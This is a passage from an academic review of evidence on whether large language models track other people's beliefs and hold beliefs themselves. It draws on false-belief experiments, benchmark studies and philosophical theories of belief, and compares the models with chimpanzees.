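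Some of the tasks used a misleading container instead of a moved object. In a typical story, a woman finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn. She cannot see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made small changes to such stories. When he made the bag transparent, so that the woman could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed the bag held chocolate. In 2024 Natalie Shapira and colleagues ran a wider set of tests and found that models often failed on altered stories. Their title asked whether the models had a "neural theory of mind" or were like Clever Hans, the horse that read its questioner's face. They concluded that shallow shortcuts could explain the models' apparent ability.

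Ullman's examples count against the claim that GPT-3.5 reliably tracked beliefs, but they don't show what it was doing instead. It may have followed a rule such as "people believe what the label says". Or it may have failed to infer that people can see what is in a transparent bag, which would be a mistake about bags rather than about belief. Asking the model what the woman could see would help to distinguish these explanations.

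Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that Kosinski's results don't force us to conclude either that language models have developed theory of mind or that the standard tests never measured it in people. They illustrate this with the mirror test, in which psychologists put a red dot on a child's forehead and watch whether the child, on seeing a mirror, touches the dot. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. The robot would pass, but we wouldn't have to conclude that it recognises itself. Nor would we have to conclude that the test is useless for children, since they don't have that program and their success needs another explanation.

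### Matching people's answers and sharing their methods

Hu and colleagues think that much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "having" a theory of mind. It can mean that a model draws the same conclusions as people do about someone's mental states from that person's actions, or that it reaches those conclusions by the same computation. Someone who looks up 7 × 8 in a table gets the same answer as someone who multiplies, but by a different method. A still stricter claim is that both people and models use a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and reason backwards from actions to infer the beliefs and desires.

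Kosinski's evidence is about the answers models give, whereas Ullman and Shapira altered the stories to learn how models compute those answers. GPT-4 could therefore match children's scores with a method that would fail in cases where a child's would not. Hu and colleagues also warn that altered stories can become so complicated that they test general reasoning rather than mindreading. They add that companies may use published test items to update their models, which improves the scores without changing the method.

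But a model doesn't have to share the human computation to mindread. It could represent what David believes in a way that no human does. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) illustrates this. Adults who know where an object has gone tend to overestimate the chance that someone who doesn't know will look there, a bias called the curse of knowledge. The experimenters gave GPT-5 and two older models a false-belief story and asked for the probability that the character would look in each container. GPT-5 gave almost 100% to the container that matched the character's belief, whether or not the story revealed where the object really was. GPT-4o was erratic, giving that container about 43% when the story did not reveal the true location and about 77% when it did, which is the opposite of the human bias.

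Signature testing looks for shared mistakes, and by that standard GPT-5's perfect answers suggest that it doesn't work the problem out as people do. The answers don't establish whether it represents the character's belief. It might represent the belief but reason differently from people, or it might follow a simple rule about where the character last saw the object, which would give the same answers.

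### The influence of the word "thinks"

Trott and colleagues tested 41 open models on 192 passages that can exclude some of the simpler rules. The passages were written from scratch for an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), to reduce the risk of contamination. They vary which location is mentioned first and which is mentioned last, so a model that relies on order of mention should not answer differently when the character sees the move.

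Trott and colleagues tested for this difference. They tried to predict each model's preference for the start location from features of the passages, with and without the information about whether the character saw the move. Including this information clearly improved the prediction for 14 of the 41 models, and all 14 preferred the start location more strongly when the character had not seen the move. Seven larger models that they tested separately, most with about 70 billion parameters, showed the same effect.

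Sensitivity in this sense is weaker than getting the answers right. Suppose a model's log-probability difference is +3 when David misses the move and +1 when he watches it. The model is sensitive to what David has seen, but it answers "garage" both times. The seven larger models got 57.8% to 73.4% of the passages right. Within the main group, accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, but even the best models did worse than people.

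The 14 models were therefore doing more than following the order of mention. But the rule that people look for things where they last saw them gives the right answer to every passage, so we cannot tell from these results whether the models were using that rule or tracking beliefs.

The experiment also revealed a behaviour rule that it wasn't designed to find. Most models were more likely to name the start location when a passage ended with "thinks" than when it ended with "looks for", although the wording doesn't change what the character saw. This tendency makes correct answers more likely in false-belief stories and less likely in true-belief ones, as OLMo 2's uneven scores showed.

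The probable explanation is how people use the word "thinks". If I say that John thinks the shop is open, you may suspect that it is shut, because otherwise I would have said that he knows it is. A model can learn from text that "thinks" often introduces something false. A test made up only of false-belief stories ending in "thinks" would therefore overstate how well a model tracks beliefs, because part of its success would come from the verb.

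People showed the same bias. In data from 613 people, who each read one passage, the effect of the verb was close to the middle of the range for the 41 models. What the character had seen affected people much more than any model, and it still affected their answers after Trott and colleagues took a model's probabilities into account. The language statistics these models had learned could explain people's response to "thinks", but not all of their response to a character missing an event. Since people respond to the verbal cue and also track what others have seen, being influenced by the cue does not prove that a subject lacks mindreading.

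### One theory or many local rules

Someone who understands minds can apply that understanding in different settings, such as a kitchen or a cinema. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o can do this, using two small worlds with the same logical structure. They ran the tests in November 2024 on a May 2024 version of the model, which is now more than two years old.

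In ContainerWorld, a character called Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has beliefs about what each contains, and he likes at least one of the fruits. In MovieWorld, the character is at a foreign film festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each lasts two hours, so he can see only one. Each film is action, romance or both, and he doesn't know for certain which.

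Every situation in one world has a counterpart in the other. For example, if Jason likes only apples and believes the apples are in the basket and the oranges are in the box, he should walk to the basket. In the matching situation, if the man at the festival likes only romances and believes the early film is an action film and the later one is a romance, he should wait for the later film.

GPT-4o predicted the character's choice for each of the 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents. In both worlds, its predictions agreed better with a program that combined the character's beliefs and desires with the cost of each option than with programs that left out one or more of these. ContainerWorld was not a very demanding test, because the full program chose the nearby box 85% of the time. Still, a program that always chose the box agreed with GPT-4o less well, so the rule "people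 take whatever is closest" cannot explain all of GPT-4o's predictions.

Muchovej and colleagues then measured the correlation between GPT-4o's answers in the two worlds. A correlation of 1 would mean that the answers followed the same pattern, and 0 that they were unrelated. They also reversed the problem, giving GPT-4o the character's action and asking what he must have believed or wanted.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds | Share of variation in common |
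|---|---|---|
| What the character will do | .48 | 23% |
| What he believes | .78 | 61% |
| What he wants | .18 | 3% |
| What he believes and wants together | .39 | 15% |

If GPT-4o used a single inner theory to make predictions from beliefs and desires, the correlations should be close to 1. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that it had no such theory. The results for desires and actions do look more like separate rules for fruit and for films. But its inferences about beliefs, which false-belief tasks test, carried over much better. GPT-4o may have had a fairly general way of working out what people believe but a poor grasp of how beliefs combine with desires.

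The comparison also has a weakness, because walking 50 steps and waiting another 85 minutes are very different demands. A sensible person might cross a room for a preferred fruit but refuse to wait for a preferred film. Muchovej and colleagues suggest that the change from effort to time lowered GPT-4o's agreement with their program in MovieWorld. They chose not to use human answers as the standard, so we don't know how close to 1 people would come.

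Their last experiment avoids this problem by checking GPT-4o's answers against each other within one world. Probability theory links predictions about actions to inferences about beliefs:

P(belief given action) ∝ P(action given belief) × P(belief)

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to Jason walking to the basket if he thinks the box holds only oranges, and 0.1 if he thinks it holds apples. If the two beliefs were equally likely beforehand and Jason walks to the basket, the model should assign a probability of 0.9 to his thinking the box holds only oranges. GPT-4o's direct inferences about beliefs did not match those implied by its predictions about actions.

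In a more lenient check, GPT-4o was given the story again with the belief or desire it had inferred from the character's action added, and was asked what the character would do. The answer should have been the original action, but again GPT-4o did not reliably give it. This result is harder to dismiss than the low correlations, because even a theory of other minds very unlike a human one should use the same connections to predict an action as to explain it.

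### When the user holds the false belief

In most false-belief tasks the mistaken person is a character in a story, but in ordinary use it is often the user. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) argued in *Belief in the Machine* that researchers had concentrated on complex abilities such as theory of mind and paid too little attention to whether models can tell belief, knowledge and fact apart. Their benchmark, KaBLE, has 13,000 questions of 13 kinds, built from 1,000 sentences about subjects such as history and medicine. Half of the sentences are true, and the researchers made the other half false by altering a detail.

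In one kind of question, a user says he believes something, such as that humans use only 10% of their brains, and then asks whether he believes it. The right answer is yes, whether or not the belief is true. A study published in 2025 tested 24 models. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports that GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the user's belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% for true beliefs to 14.4% for false ones. The models often corrected the false claim instead of confirming that the user believed it.

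A model would produce this pattern if it followed a simple rule of answering yes when the sentence is true and no when it is false. Always following that rule would get every true belief right and every false one wrong, and DeepSeek R1 came fairly close to that. But an even simpler rule, repeating what the user has just said he believes, would get a perfect score on both. A high score on these questions is therefore little evidence of mindreading. It is also hard to attribute a low score to an inability to work out what the user believes, because he has just said so.

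Training is a more likely cause. Developers reward models for accurate and helpful answers, and correcting a mistake is usually helpful. The researchers suggest a similar explanation, and another of their results supports it. Newer models acknowledged a false belief 95% of the time when it belonged to someone called James or Mary, compared with 62.6% when it belonged to the user. A model that could not represent false beliefs at all should have failed in both cases.

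James Zou, the study's senior author, concludes that language models "do not have a good mental model of the users". The figure for James and Mary suggests a narrower failure, that models can attribute false beliefs but don't reliably attribute them to the person they are talking to. A sceptic can reply that an ability that depends on whether the prompt says "James" or "I" is tied to particular wording rather than to beliefs in general. On either reading, the failure matters in practice because, as Zou points out, a tutor who cannot acknowledge a student's confusion will struggle to clear it up.

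Small changes in wording had large effects. When the question became "Do I really believe" something, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs fell from 94.2% to 63.6%. The researchers saw this as a sign of superficial pattern matching. But "really" may turn the question into one about the user's sincerity, and a person might hesitate too. Models also rarely objected when a speaker claimed to know something false. They should have pointed out that the speaker only believed it, since people can believe falsehoods but cannot know them.

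### Fitting rival strategies to players' choices

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, wrote several strategies as equations and measured how well each predicted what players did in repeated games. Arguments about behaviour rules often address only whether some rule could have produced a result. The players were 251 people and 2,099 model agents, each agent being a separate run of one of four models.

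In the inspection game, an employee chooses in each round whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee earns more by shirking if the employer doesn't inspect, and more by working if the employer does. People and models played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adapted to their choices.

A player could do reasonably well without thinking about the employer at all, by repeating whatever has paid off. This reward-learning strategy keeps a value V for a choice and adjusts it after each reward R:

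new V = V + η(R − V)

The learning rate η sets how far one result moves the value. A second strategy, fictitious play, keeps an estimate P of the probability that the employer will not inspect:

new P = P + η(N − P)

N is 1 if the employer did not inspect and 0 if it did. The employee tends to shirk when P is above 0.5 and to work when it is below. A third strategy, influence play, also allows for the employer's reaction to the employee:

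new P = P + η(N − P) + κ(W − E)

W is 1 if the employee worked and 0 if it shirked. E is the employee's estimate of how likely the employer thought the employee was to work, and κ sets how much this matters. If κ is 0, influence play is the same as fictitious play.

The strategies can lead to different choices after the same events. Suppose P is 0.5, η is 0.1, κ is 0.4 and E is 0.2, and the employee shirks without being caught. In fictitious play, P rises to 0.55, so the employee tends to shirk again. In influence play, the last term subtracts 0.08 because the employer has now seen the employee shirk and may be more watchful. P falls to 0.47, so the employee tends to work.

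| Strategy | What it keeps track of | Tendency after shirking without an inspection | Players it predicted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learning | How well each choice has paid | Shirk again | DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 |
| Fictitious play | How often the employer inspects | Shirk again | DeepSeek, when told to predict the employer's choice first |
| Influence play | How often the employer inspects and what it expects of the employee | Sometimes work | People and GPT-5; also GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, when told to predict first |

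Sohail and colleagues fitted each strategy to the choices and estimated how well it would predict choices it had not been fitted to. They also included a player that works with a fixed probability and never learns. Under the ordinary prompt, no learning strategy predicted Gemini's choices better than this non-learning player did.

This makes part of the behaviour-rule objection measurable. The rule that ignores the employer best fit the choices of DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 under the ordinary prompt. Influence play fit GPT-5's choices better than that rule did, although nobody had told GPT-5 to think about the employer. GPT-5 also earned about as much as people did, averaging 0.533 per round compared with their 0.545, on a scale from 0 to 1.

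The best-fitting strategy is only the best of those compared, and it may still describe the player poorly. We calculate from Sohail and colleagues' scores that influence play typically gave GPT-5's actual choices a probability of about 57% and people's choices about 54%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The researchers also simulated players from the fitted strategies. The simulated GPT-5 worked about as often as the real one and earned about as much, but it changed its choice in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for the real one. For DeepSeek, the simulated reward learner worked in 66% of rounds, whereas DeepSeek worked in 1.4%, so a simple habit of shirking would have been a much closer match.

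In a second game, rock-paper-scissors, players faced three programs for 40 rounds each. The simplest did not reason about its opponent, the next reasoned one step ahead and the last reasoned two. Models chose between the letters J, Q and Z so that habits from rock-paper-scissors would not affect them. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three programs. As the programs became more sophisticated, GPT-5's scores rose, people's fell slightly and DeepSeek's fell steeply. A strategy that simulates the opponent's reasoning at several depths predicted GPT-5's choices best, and reward learning again predicted them less well.

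GPT-5 could reason for as long as it needed and saw a record of the last ten rounds, while people had three seconds to choose and had to rely on memory. Its higher scores therefore don't show that it would read an opponent better than people under the same conditions.

A sceptic about mindreading can also point out that influence play is itself a rule that leads from past moves to the next move. The quantity E stands for what the employer expects, but the equation calculates it from what the employer has done. The employer was a program, so a player could predict its reactions correctly without being right about anyone's beliefs. Povinelli's logical problem therefore remains, but the sceptic now has to write down a particular rule and test it against influence play. Reward learning is the obvious candidate for a player that does not consider its opponent, and it did worse for GPT-5.

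### Acting on what others know

A model can describe a character's false belief correctly and still fail to take that belief into account when it acts. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, gave 28 models a text game in which they had to act on what others knew. The model plays on a team with B against C and D. The players watch objects go into containers, and some leave the room and miss what happens next. The model can then tell another player what is in a container, ask another player, or pass. Telling or asking loses half a point, and passing loses nothing. At the end, one player has to say what is in a particular container, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point.

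Suppose B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D then moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. If B has to say what is in the bag, the model should tell B about the ball. If B had stayed in the room, telling B would waste half a point. If C had to answer instead of B, the model should pass or lie.

When models had to answer without written reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the most recent ones did as well as people at judging whether a teammate knew what was in the container. With written reasoning, the best models were almost perfect. Only ten people took part, enough to show that people can play the game but too few to support fine comparisons.

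Ackerman also asked some of the stronger models direct questions about the same scenes. Without reasoning, they correctly named the content of a teammate's false belief 99.7% of the time. When they had to choose an action that depended on whether the teammate's belief was true or false, they averaged 64.3%, often telling a teammate something the teammate already believed. When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew, the models scored 97.4%, so they understood the rules of the game. They had trouble working out the players' beliefs from the events in a form that the models could act on.

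To test whether the successful models were tracking beliefs, Ackerman made the stories harder in two ways. Among models that answered immediately, adding irrelevant events had little consistent effect on accuracy, but adding events that changed what someone knew or believed lowered it. We would expect this pattern from a model that keeps a record of each player's beliefs, because the second kind of event gives it more to update.

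Some rules would also produce this pattern. In one of the harder stories, the teammate leaves, someone moves the object away and someone moves it back, so the teammate's belief becomes false and then true again. A model with the rule "a teammate who has missed a move needs to be told" would do well on the easy stories and fail on this one. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to check which of the harder stories the models got wrong.

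The models failed most clearly at tracking their own knowledge. If the player leaves the room while others remain, someone may change a container's contents without the player knowing, so the player should ask its teammate. Without reasoning, no model did notably better than chance at this, and even the strong models answered only 61.5% of direct questions about it correctly. With reasoning, some reached the human level. The difficulty may come from how the game presents events. The text describes moves that B misses but leaves out those that the player misses, so the model has to infer from the rules that something may have happened.

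In the goggles test, an ape has to use its own experience to work out what someone else can see. Some philosophers and psychologists think that people understand others in a similar way, by imagining themselves in the other's place. This account doesn't fit models that judged a teammate's ignorance well and their own badly. These models probably didn't judge the teammate by extending an understanding of their own position in the game.

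### Beliefs about beliefs

Some researchers try to make simple rules fail by asking about beliefs several levels deep, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. But such a question can be much easier than it sounds. If all four watched someone put the cake in the fridge, and each saw the others watching, the answer is "the fridge" whichever names the question uses.

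*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how hard a question about nested beliefs really is. It finds the latest event that settles what Amy thinks, then the latest one that settles what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on. The number of different events is the question's effective order. In an older benchmark called Hi-ToM, only 3 of the 120 questions that were four levels deep had an effective order of four. For 85% of the 120, the right answer was also the answer to a shallower question or the object's true location. A model could have scored well on these questions while ignoring most of the names.

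You and colleagues wrote new stories in which every level depends on a different event, and gave them to four models of 2026. When the models answered directly, the averages were:

| Levels of belief | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Average of four models | 73.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% |

The small rise at the fifth level may come from another shortcut. The deepest belief in these stories usually depends on one of the earliest events, so a model that names an early location is sometimes right. When the models could reason before answering, the averages were higher, at 60.5% for the fourth level and 57.9% for the fifth.

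People found the questions hard too. In a small pilot study in which they could not reread the stories, they got 33.3% right overall and about 9% at the fourth and fifth levels. They got 41.7% on four-level comparison questions that allowed shortcuts. Failing at the fourth level is therefore no reason to deny that a model reads minds, unless we also deny it of people. The results do show that earlier scores on deep questions overstated the abilities of both models and people.

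With two smaller open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, You and colleagues could also check which part of a story an answer depended on. They blocked the model's access to one paragraph at a time and measured how much less probable its answer became. When the answer was right, blocking the paragraph with the event that settled the full question made the answer more than 100,000 times less probable. Blocking the paragraphs that settled only the shallower questions had much less effect. When the model had wrongly given the answer to a shallower question, that answer usually depended most on the paragraph that settled the shallower question.

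The network's correct answers therefore depended on the events that should determine them, which a lucky guess or a habit of naming an early location would not explain. Its wrong answers often came from following the chain of beliefs only part of the way. Neither result shows how the network represents the information it extracts from the paragraph, and a sceptic could still say that it represents who witnessed which event rather than who believes what.

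You and colleagues also built a system that makes this distinction hard to maintain. A language model reads the story and records each event, including who learned of it and who knew that they had. An ordinary computer program then answers the question by finding the latest event that fits each step in the chain of names. With reasoning switched on for the first stage, the system raised the average to 83.2% at the fourth level and 85.8% at the fifth. When the researchers supplied correct records for a set of 90 questions, the program answered all of them correctly. The program follows an explicit rule, and anyone can inspect each step. But the records also cover lies and misperceptions, so the rule uses information about what each person takes to be true, even when it is false.

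## What a belief is and how much of it behaviour can show

Experiments with false-belief stories and games test whether a model keeps track of what other people believe, but they leave open whether the model believes anything itself. The answer depends partly on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that even for people and dogs. Some think believing something is just behaving in certain ways, while others think the behaviour is only a sign of an internal state. So they also disagree about what it would mean to find that a simple rule produces the behaviour.

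### Three theories of belief

The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see this, so it paws at the oak's trunk and barks up into the branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak.

According to interpretationism, the dog believes the cat is up the oak if crediting it with that belief, and with a desire to catch the cat, is the best way to predict and make sense of what it does. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that, on this theory, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. For example, climbing the oak would help the dog catch the cat only if the cat were there. Daniel Dennett, the best-known interpretationist,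 thought that predictions based on beliefs and desires succeed because they pick out real patterns that a purely physical description would miss. Shevlin (2026) stresses in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that Dennett did not regard beliefs as convenient fictions.

For an interpretationist, the dog's behaviour, including what it would do in other situations, makes it a believer. If we found that the dog runs to whatever tree the cat was last heading for, we could still say that it believes the cat is in the oak, because following this rule may be how the dog comes to behave like a believer. We would have to stop saying so if the rule predicted the dog's behaviour better than the belief did. For example, a dog that saw the cat sitting in the maple and still barked at the oak would be following the rule, but we could not make sense of its behaviour by saying that it thought the cat was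 in the oak.

Eric Schwitzgebel, one of the two philosophers behind the mimicry argument, defends a form of dispositionalism. On his view, to believe something is to fit, closely enough, the pattern of dispositions we regard as typical of someone who believes it. A person who thinks the cat is in the oak will tend to say so, look up into the oak, conclude that the maple is empty and feel surprised if the cat jumps out of the maple. Since some of these are dispositions to feel or infer, outward behaviour is only part of the belief. People can also fit the pattern only partly. A teacher may sincerely say that two groups of pupils are equally able, yet feel surprised whenever someone from one of the groups says something clever. Schwitzgebel thinks that in such cases there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether the person has the belief. On this view, a simple rule behind the behaviour would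 count against a belief only if it meant that many of the typical dispositions were missing.

In Jerry Fodor's representationalism, behaviour is evidence of belief but not part of what belief is. The dog believes that the cat is in the oak if it has an inner representation with that content that combines with its desires to produce its actions. Fodor also required these representations to have parts that the thinker can recombine, so that a creature able to think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. On this theory, two dogs could behave identically in every situation though only one had beliefs, and Block's lookup machine would have none however well it talked. If the dog followed a simple rule that worked without any inner state representing the cat's location, it would not have the belief. But a rule such as "go where the cat is" requires something inside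 the dog to track the cat's location, and that might be the belief.

### Davidson's argument from surprise

Donald Davidson denied that Malcolm's dog has any beliefs. In *Rational Animals* (1982), before giving his main argument, he asked what exactly the dog is supposed to think. If the oak is also the oldest tree in the garden, a person could believe that the cat is in the oak without believing that it is in the oldest tree, but we can't tell from anything the dog does whether it draws such distinctions. Davidson added that a creature can have beliefs about trees only if it has many other beliefs, such as that trees grow. These points make it hard to put the dog's belief into words, but they don't show that it has no beliefs.

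1. Anything that has beliefs can be surprised.
2. To be surprised is to become aware that something one believed was false.
3. This awareness requires the concept of a belief, which is the concept of something that can be false even though one takes it to be true.
4. Only a creature that communicates with others in language can have this concept.
5. A creature without language therefore has no beliefs.

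To explain the second premise, Davidson imagined believing that he had a coin in his pocket and then finding the pocket empty. He has to notice the difference between what he thought and how things are; acting as if there were a coin and then stopping is not enough. For the fourth premise, he pictured a triangle formed by an object and two speakers who respond to it and to each other. When their responses differ, the speakers have a use for the idea that one of them is wrong. He admitted he could not prove that this was the only way to acquire the idea.

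If Davidson is right, nothing can have beliefs unless it can also ascribe them. Sceptics about animal mindreading assume otherwise, since they credit chimpanzees with beliefs about food but not with beliefs about beliefs. They should reject his second premise. A dog that finds the oak empty may stop, look around and try the maple. To do this, it has to change its view of where the cat is, but it doesn't have to think about its earlier view. Davidson would say that this description is too easy to apply, because someone who didn't know how a heat-seeking missile worked might also explain its path by what it wanted and believed. That is a reason to ask for better evidence than a single chase, but it doesn't show that the missile lacks beliefs because it lacks the concept of belief.

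Unlike the dog, a language model can say that it was wrong. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, give the example of a user who tells ChatGPT that Gareth Evans, not John McDowell, wrote *The Varieties of Reference*. ChatGPT acknowledges its mistake and changes its answer. Because it uses the words for being wrong at the right moment, Davidson's argument cannot exclude it for the reason it excludes the dog. But Davidson requires more than the right words. The speakers in his triangle can both turn to the object they are discussing, whereas a model that receives only text can respond to a speaker but has no independent access to the book. On his account, such a model may therefore lack the concept of belief even though it uses the word correctly.

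### One belief behind many responses

Jonathan Bennett, one of the philosophers who suggested the false-belief test, proposed a way to infer beliefs from behaviour without language. Bennett (1991) begins *How to read minds in behavior* by warning that, since actions depend on beliefs and desires together, we can explain any action by inventing a suitable pair. We could say that a monkey screams because it wants to eat an eagle and thinks the scream will make the eagle fall dead. We can limit such inventions by finding out what the monkey can sense. An animal's basic desires also stay fairly constant, so an explanation of what it does today has to fit what it does tomorrow.

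Suppose an animal makes a certain call whenever a dark patch covers at least 1% of a clear sky. A reflex could explain this. Suppose we then find that it makes the same call in response to a particular smell, a rustle in the grass, a footprint and dozens of other things. We could posit a separate reflex for each. But if these occasions have no colour, shape, smell or sound in common, and each gives the animal evidence that a predator is nearby, then the simplest account of when it calls has to mention that a predator is nearby. Bennett thinks this justifies us in saying that the animal believes there is a predator nearby. We can also tell what the belief is about from what the occasions have in common.

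The test can fail, because researchers might discover a faint smell that was present every time, and one reflex to that smell would then be enough to explain the behaviour. The idea resembles Whiten's intervening variable, a single inner state that links several cues to several responses. Bennett adds a way to say what such a state is about.

Bennett was unsure whether there has to be such a state. Suppose the animal's brain turned out to contain thousands of mechanisms, each linking one stimulus to one response, with nothing responsible for the pattern as a whole. Bennett was sometimes inclined to say that the animal would still have the belief, as an interpretationist might, whereas Fodor would have to say that it did not. New evidence can help settle whether an animal is like this. An animal with only separate links would have none for a sign of danger that neither it nor its ancestors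 had met, so if it calls in response to such a sign, the links cannot be the whole explanation.

Bennett thought it much harder to show that an animal wants others to believe something. A monkey that calls to make its companions run may be thinking only about their running. He would need a case where the companions used the information in many ways that served no single purpose, for instance if the call announced an object they could eat, shelter under or crack nuts with. He doubted that any nonhuman animal would provide one. If Davidson was right that having beliefs requires the concept of belief, we would need evidence like this before saying that a monkey believes there is a leopard nearby.

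We can look for the same unity in a language model. It may say that Austin is the capital of Texas when asked in French, correct a user who places the governor's office in Houston, and plan a visit to the state capitol. These prompts need not share a phrase. But Bennett deliberately excluded linguistic behaviour from his test, because he thought we can recognise speech as meaningful only if we can find out independently what the speaker thinks and wants. Almost everything a chatbot does is linguistic, so applying his test to it assumes that its words mean what they would mean if a person used them.

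### Chimpanzees that change their minds

A belief should change when the evidence for it does. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, tested this in five experiments at a sanctuary in Uganda, with 15 to 23 chimpanzees in each. In the basic version, an experimenter hid food in one of two boxes and gave the chimpanzee a clue pointing to one of them. After the chimpanzee chose a box, the experimenter gave a clue pointing to the other box and let the chimpanzee choose again.

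According to *Chimps Can Revise Beliefs When Confronted With Conflicting Evidence. Can You?* (Luntz, 2025), seeing the food was the strongest clue, hearing it was the second strongest, and traces of food near a box were the weakest.

| Experiment | Clues | Result | Rule that the result counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sight of food in one box and a rattle from the other, in either order | More switching when the stronger clue came second | "Follow the latest clue" or "keep to the first choice" |
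| 2 | A rattle from one box and crumbs near the other, in either order | The same | The same rules, and "ignore a rattle if there is another clue" |
| 3 | Sight of food in one box, a rattle from another and no clue for a third; the experimenter then removed the box with visible food | Most chose the box that had rattled | "Remember only the best box, and guess if it goes" |
| 4 | A repeat of an earlier clue, or a new one | More switching after the new clue | "Count the clues" |
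| 5 | An object that explained away the first clue, or one that did not | More switching when the clue was explained away | "Rank the boxes by the type of clue" |

The conference abstract *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* gives statistics for three of these experiments. Fifteen chimpanzees took part in the first two, and the order of the clues had a clear effect in both (χ² = 14.03 and χ² = 20.52, each with p < 0.001). A fixed ranking would still explain these results if the sight of food ranked first, the sound of food second and crumbs third. Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that the chimpanzees gave no type of evidence a fixed value and weighed clues against each other. But a fixed ranking can also place a rattle above crumbs and below the sight of food. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, said in Krywko's *The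 evolution of rationality* (2025) that he thought many other animals would pass these two tests.

A ranking also explains the third experiment, provided the chimpanzee remembers the runner-up. The fourth is harder to explain this way. When the experimenter shook the same box again, the second rattle had little further effect. A new kind of clue, such as the sight of another piece of food dropping into a box, had more effect, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*. The chimpanzees may have understood that the second rattle gave them no new information. They may instead have grown used to the sound, or gone where there seemed to be more food. Luntz reports that weak signs of two treats could draw them away from strong signs of one.

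The fifth experiment is the most informative. In one version, a chimpanzee heard a box rattle and chose it, and the experimenter then took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. In another version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued on or a clear screen. The 22 chimpanzees switched to the other box significantly more often after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the clear screen (χ² = 16.27, p < 0.001), and the effect was about as large for sight as for sound.

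No ranking of clue types predicts this, because the first clue was the same whether the experimenter then produced a stone or a leaf. The rule "switch when the experimenter shows you something" fails too. A sceptic could propose one rule about stones and another about pictures, but a stone and a picture of an apple both remove the reason to expect food in the box, even though they have no relevant look or sound in common. This is the kind of unity Bennett asked for, although two cases are far fewer than the dozens he imagined.

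Across the five experiments, the chimpanzees made the rational choice two to three times as often as the other one, or about 67% to 75% of the time. Engelmann gave Krywko a rougher figure of 80% and said that about 18 of 20 animals followed the expected pattern.

Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees represent their evidence explicitly and reflect on it. The results are better evidence of belief than of reflection. A chimpanzee that realises a stone made the noise no longer has a reason to expect food there. It needs beliefs about stones, noises and food, but it does not need to think about its own beliefs. Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in the study, accepts that the animals reflect. But he said in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that he did not know what form their thoughts take, since they have no language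 to put them in. They may think mainly in pictures.

Davidson could reply, perhaps rightly, that the chimpanzees changed their choices without noticing that they had been wrong. But they kept a view when the evidence against it was weak and dropped it when its support disappeared, which is much of what we expect from a believer. Someone who still denies that they have beliefs has to explain why noticing one's own error is part of believing anything rather than a further ability that some believers have.

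### Beliefs about a world the model cannot check

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, imagines Alice asking which country lies to the south of Rwanda. Her friend Bob says Burundi, and so does BOT, a simple question-answering program that runs on a language model. In casual conversation Alice can say that both knew. But Bob can look at a map, ask someone who has been there or argue the point, and he can change his mind as a result. BOT can do none of this. Shanahan argues that a system has beliefs about the world we share only if it can update them in the light of evidence from that world. This requirement applies to having any such beliefs at all, not to each belief separately, so Bob can meet it even if he has never seen Burundi.

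He also argues, about the bare network, that knowing the word "Burundi" is likely to come next is different from knowing where Burundi is, just as knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" is different from knowing a fact about stars. The two kinds of knowledge do differ, but a network might use a representation of where the countries lie to predict the word.

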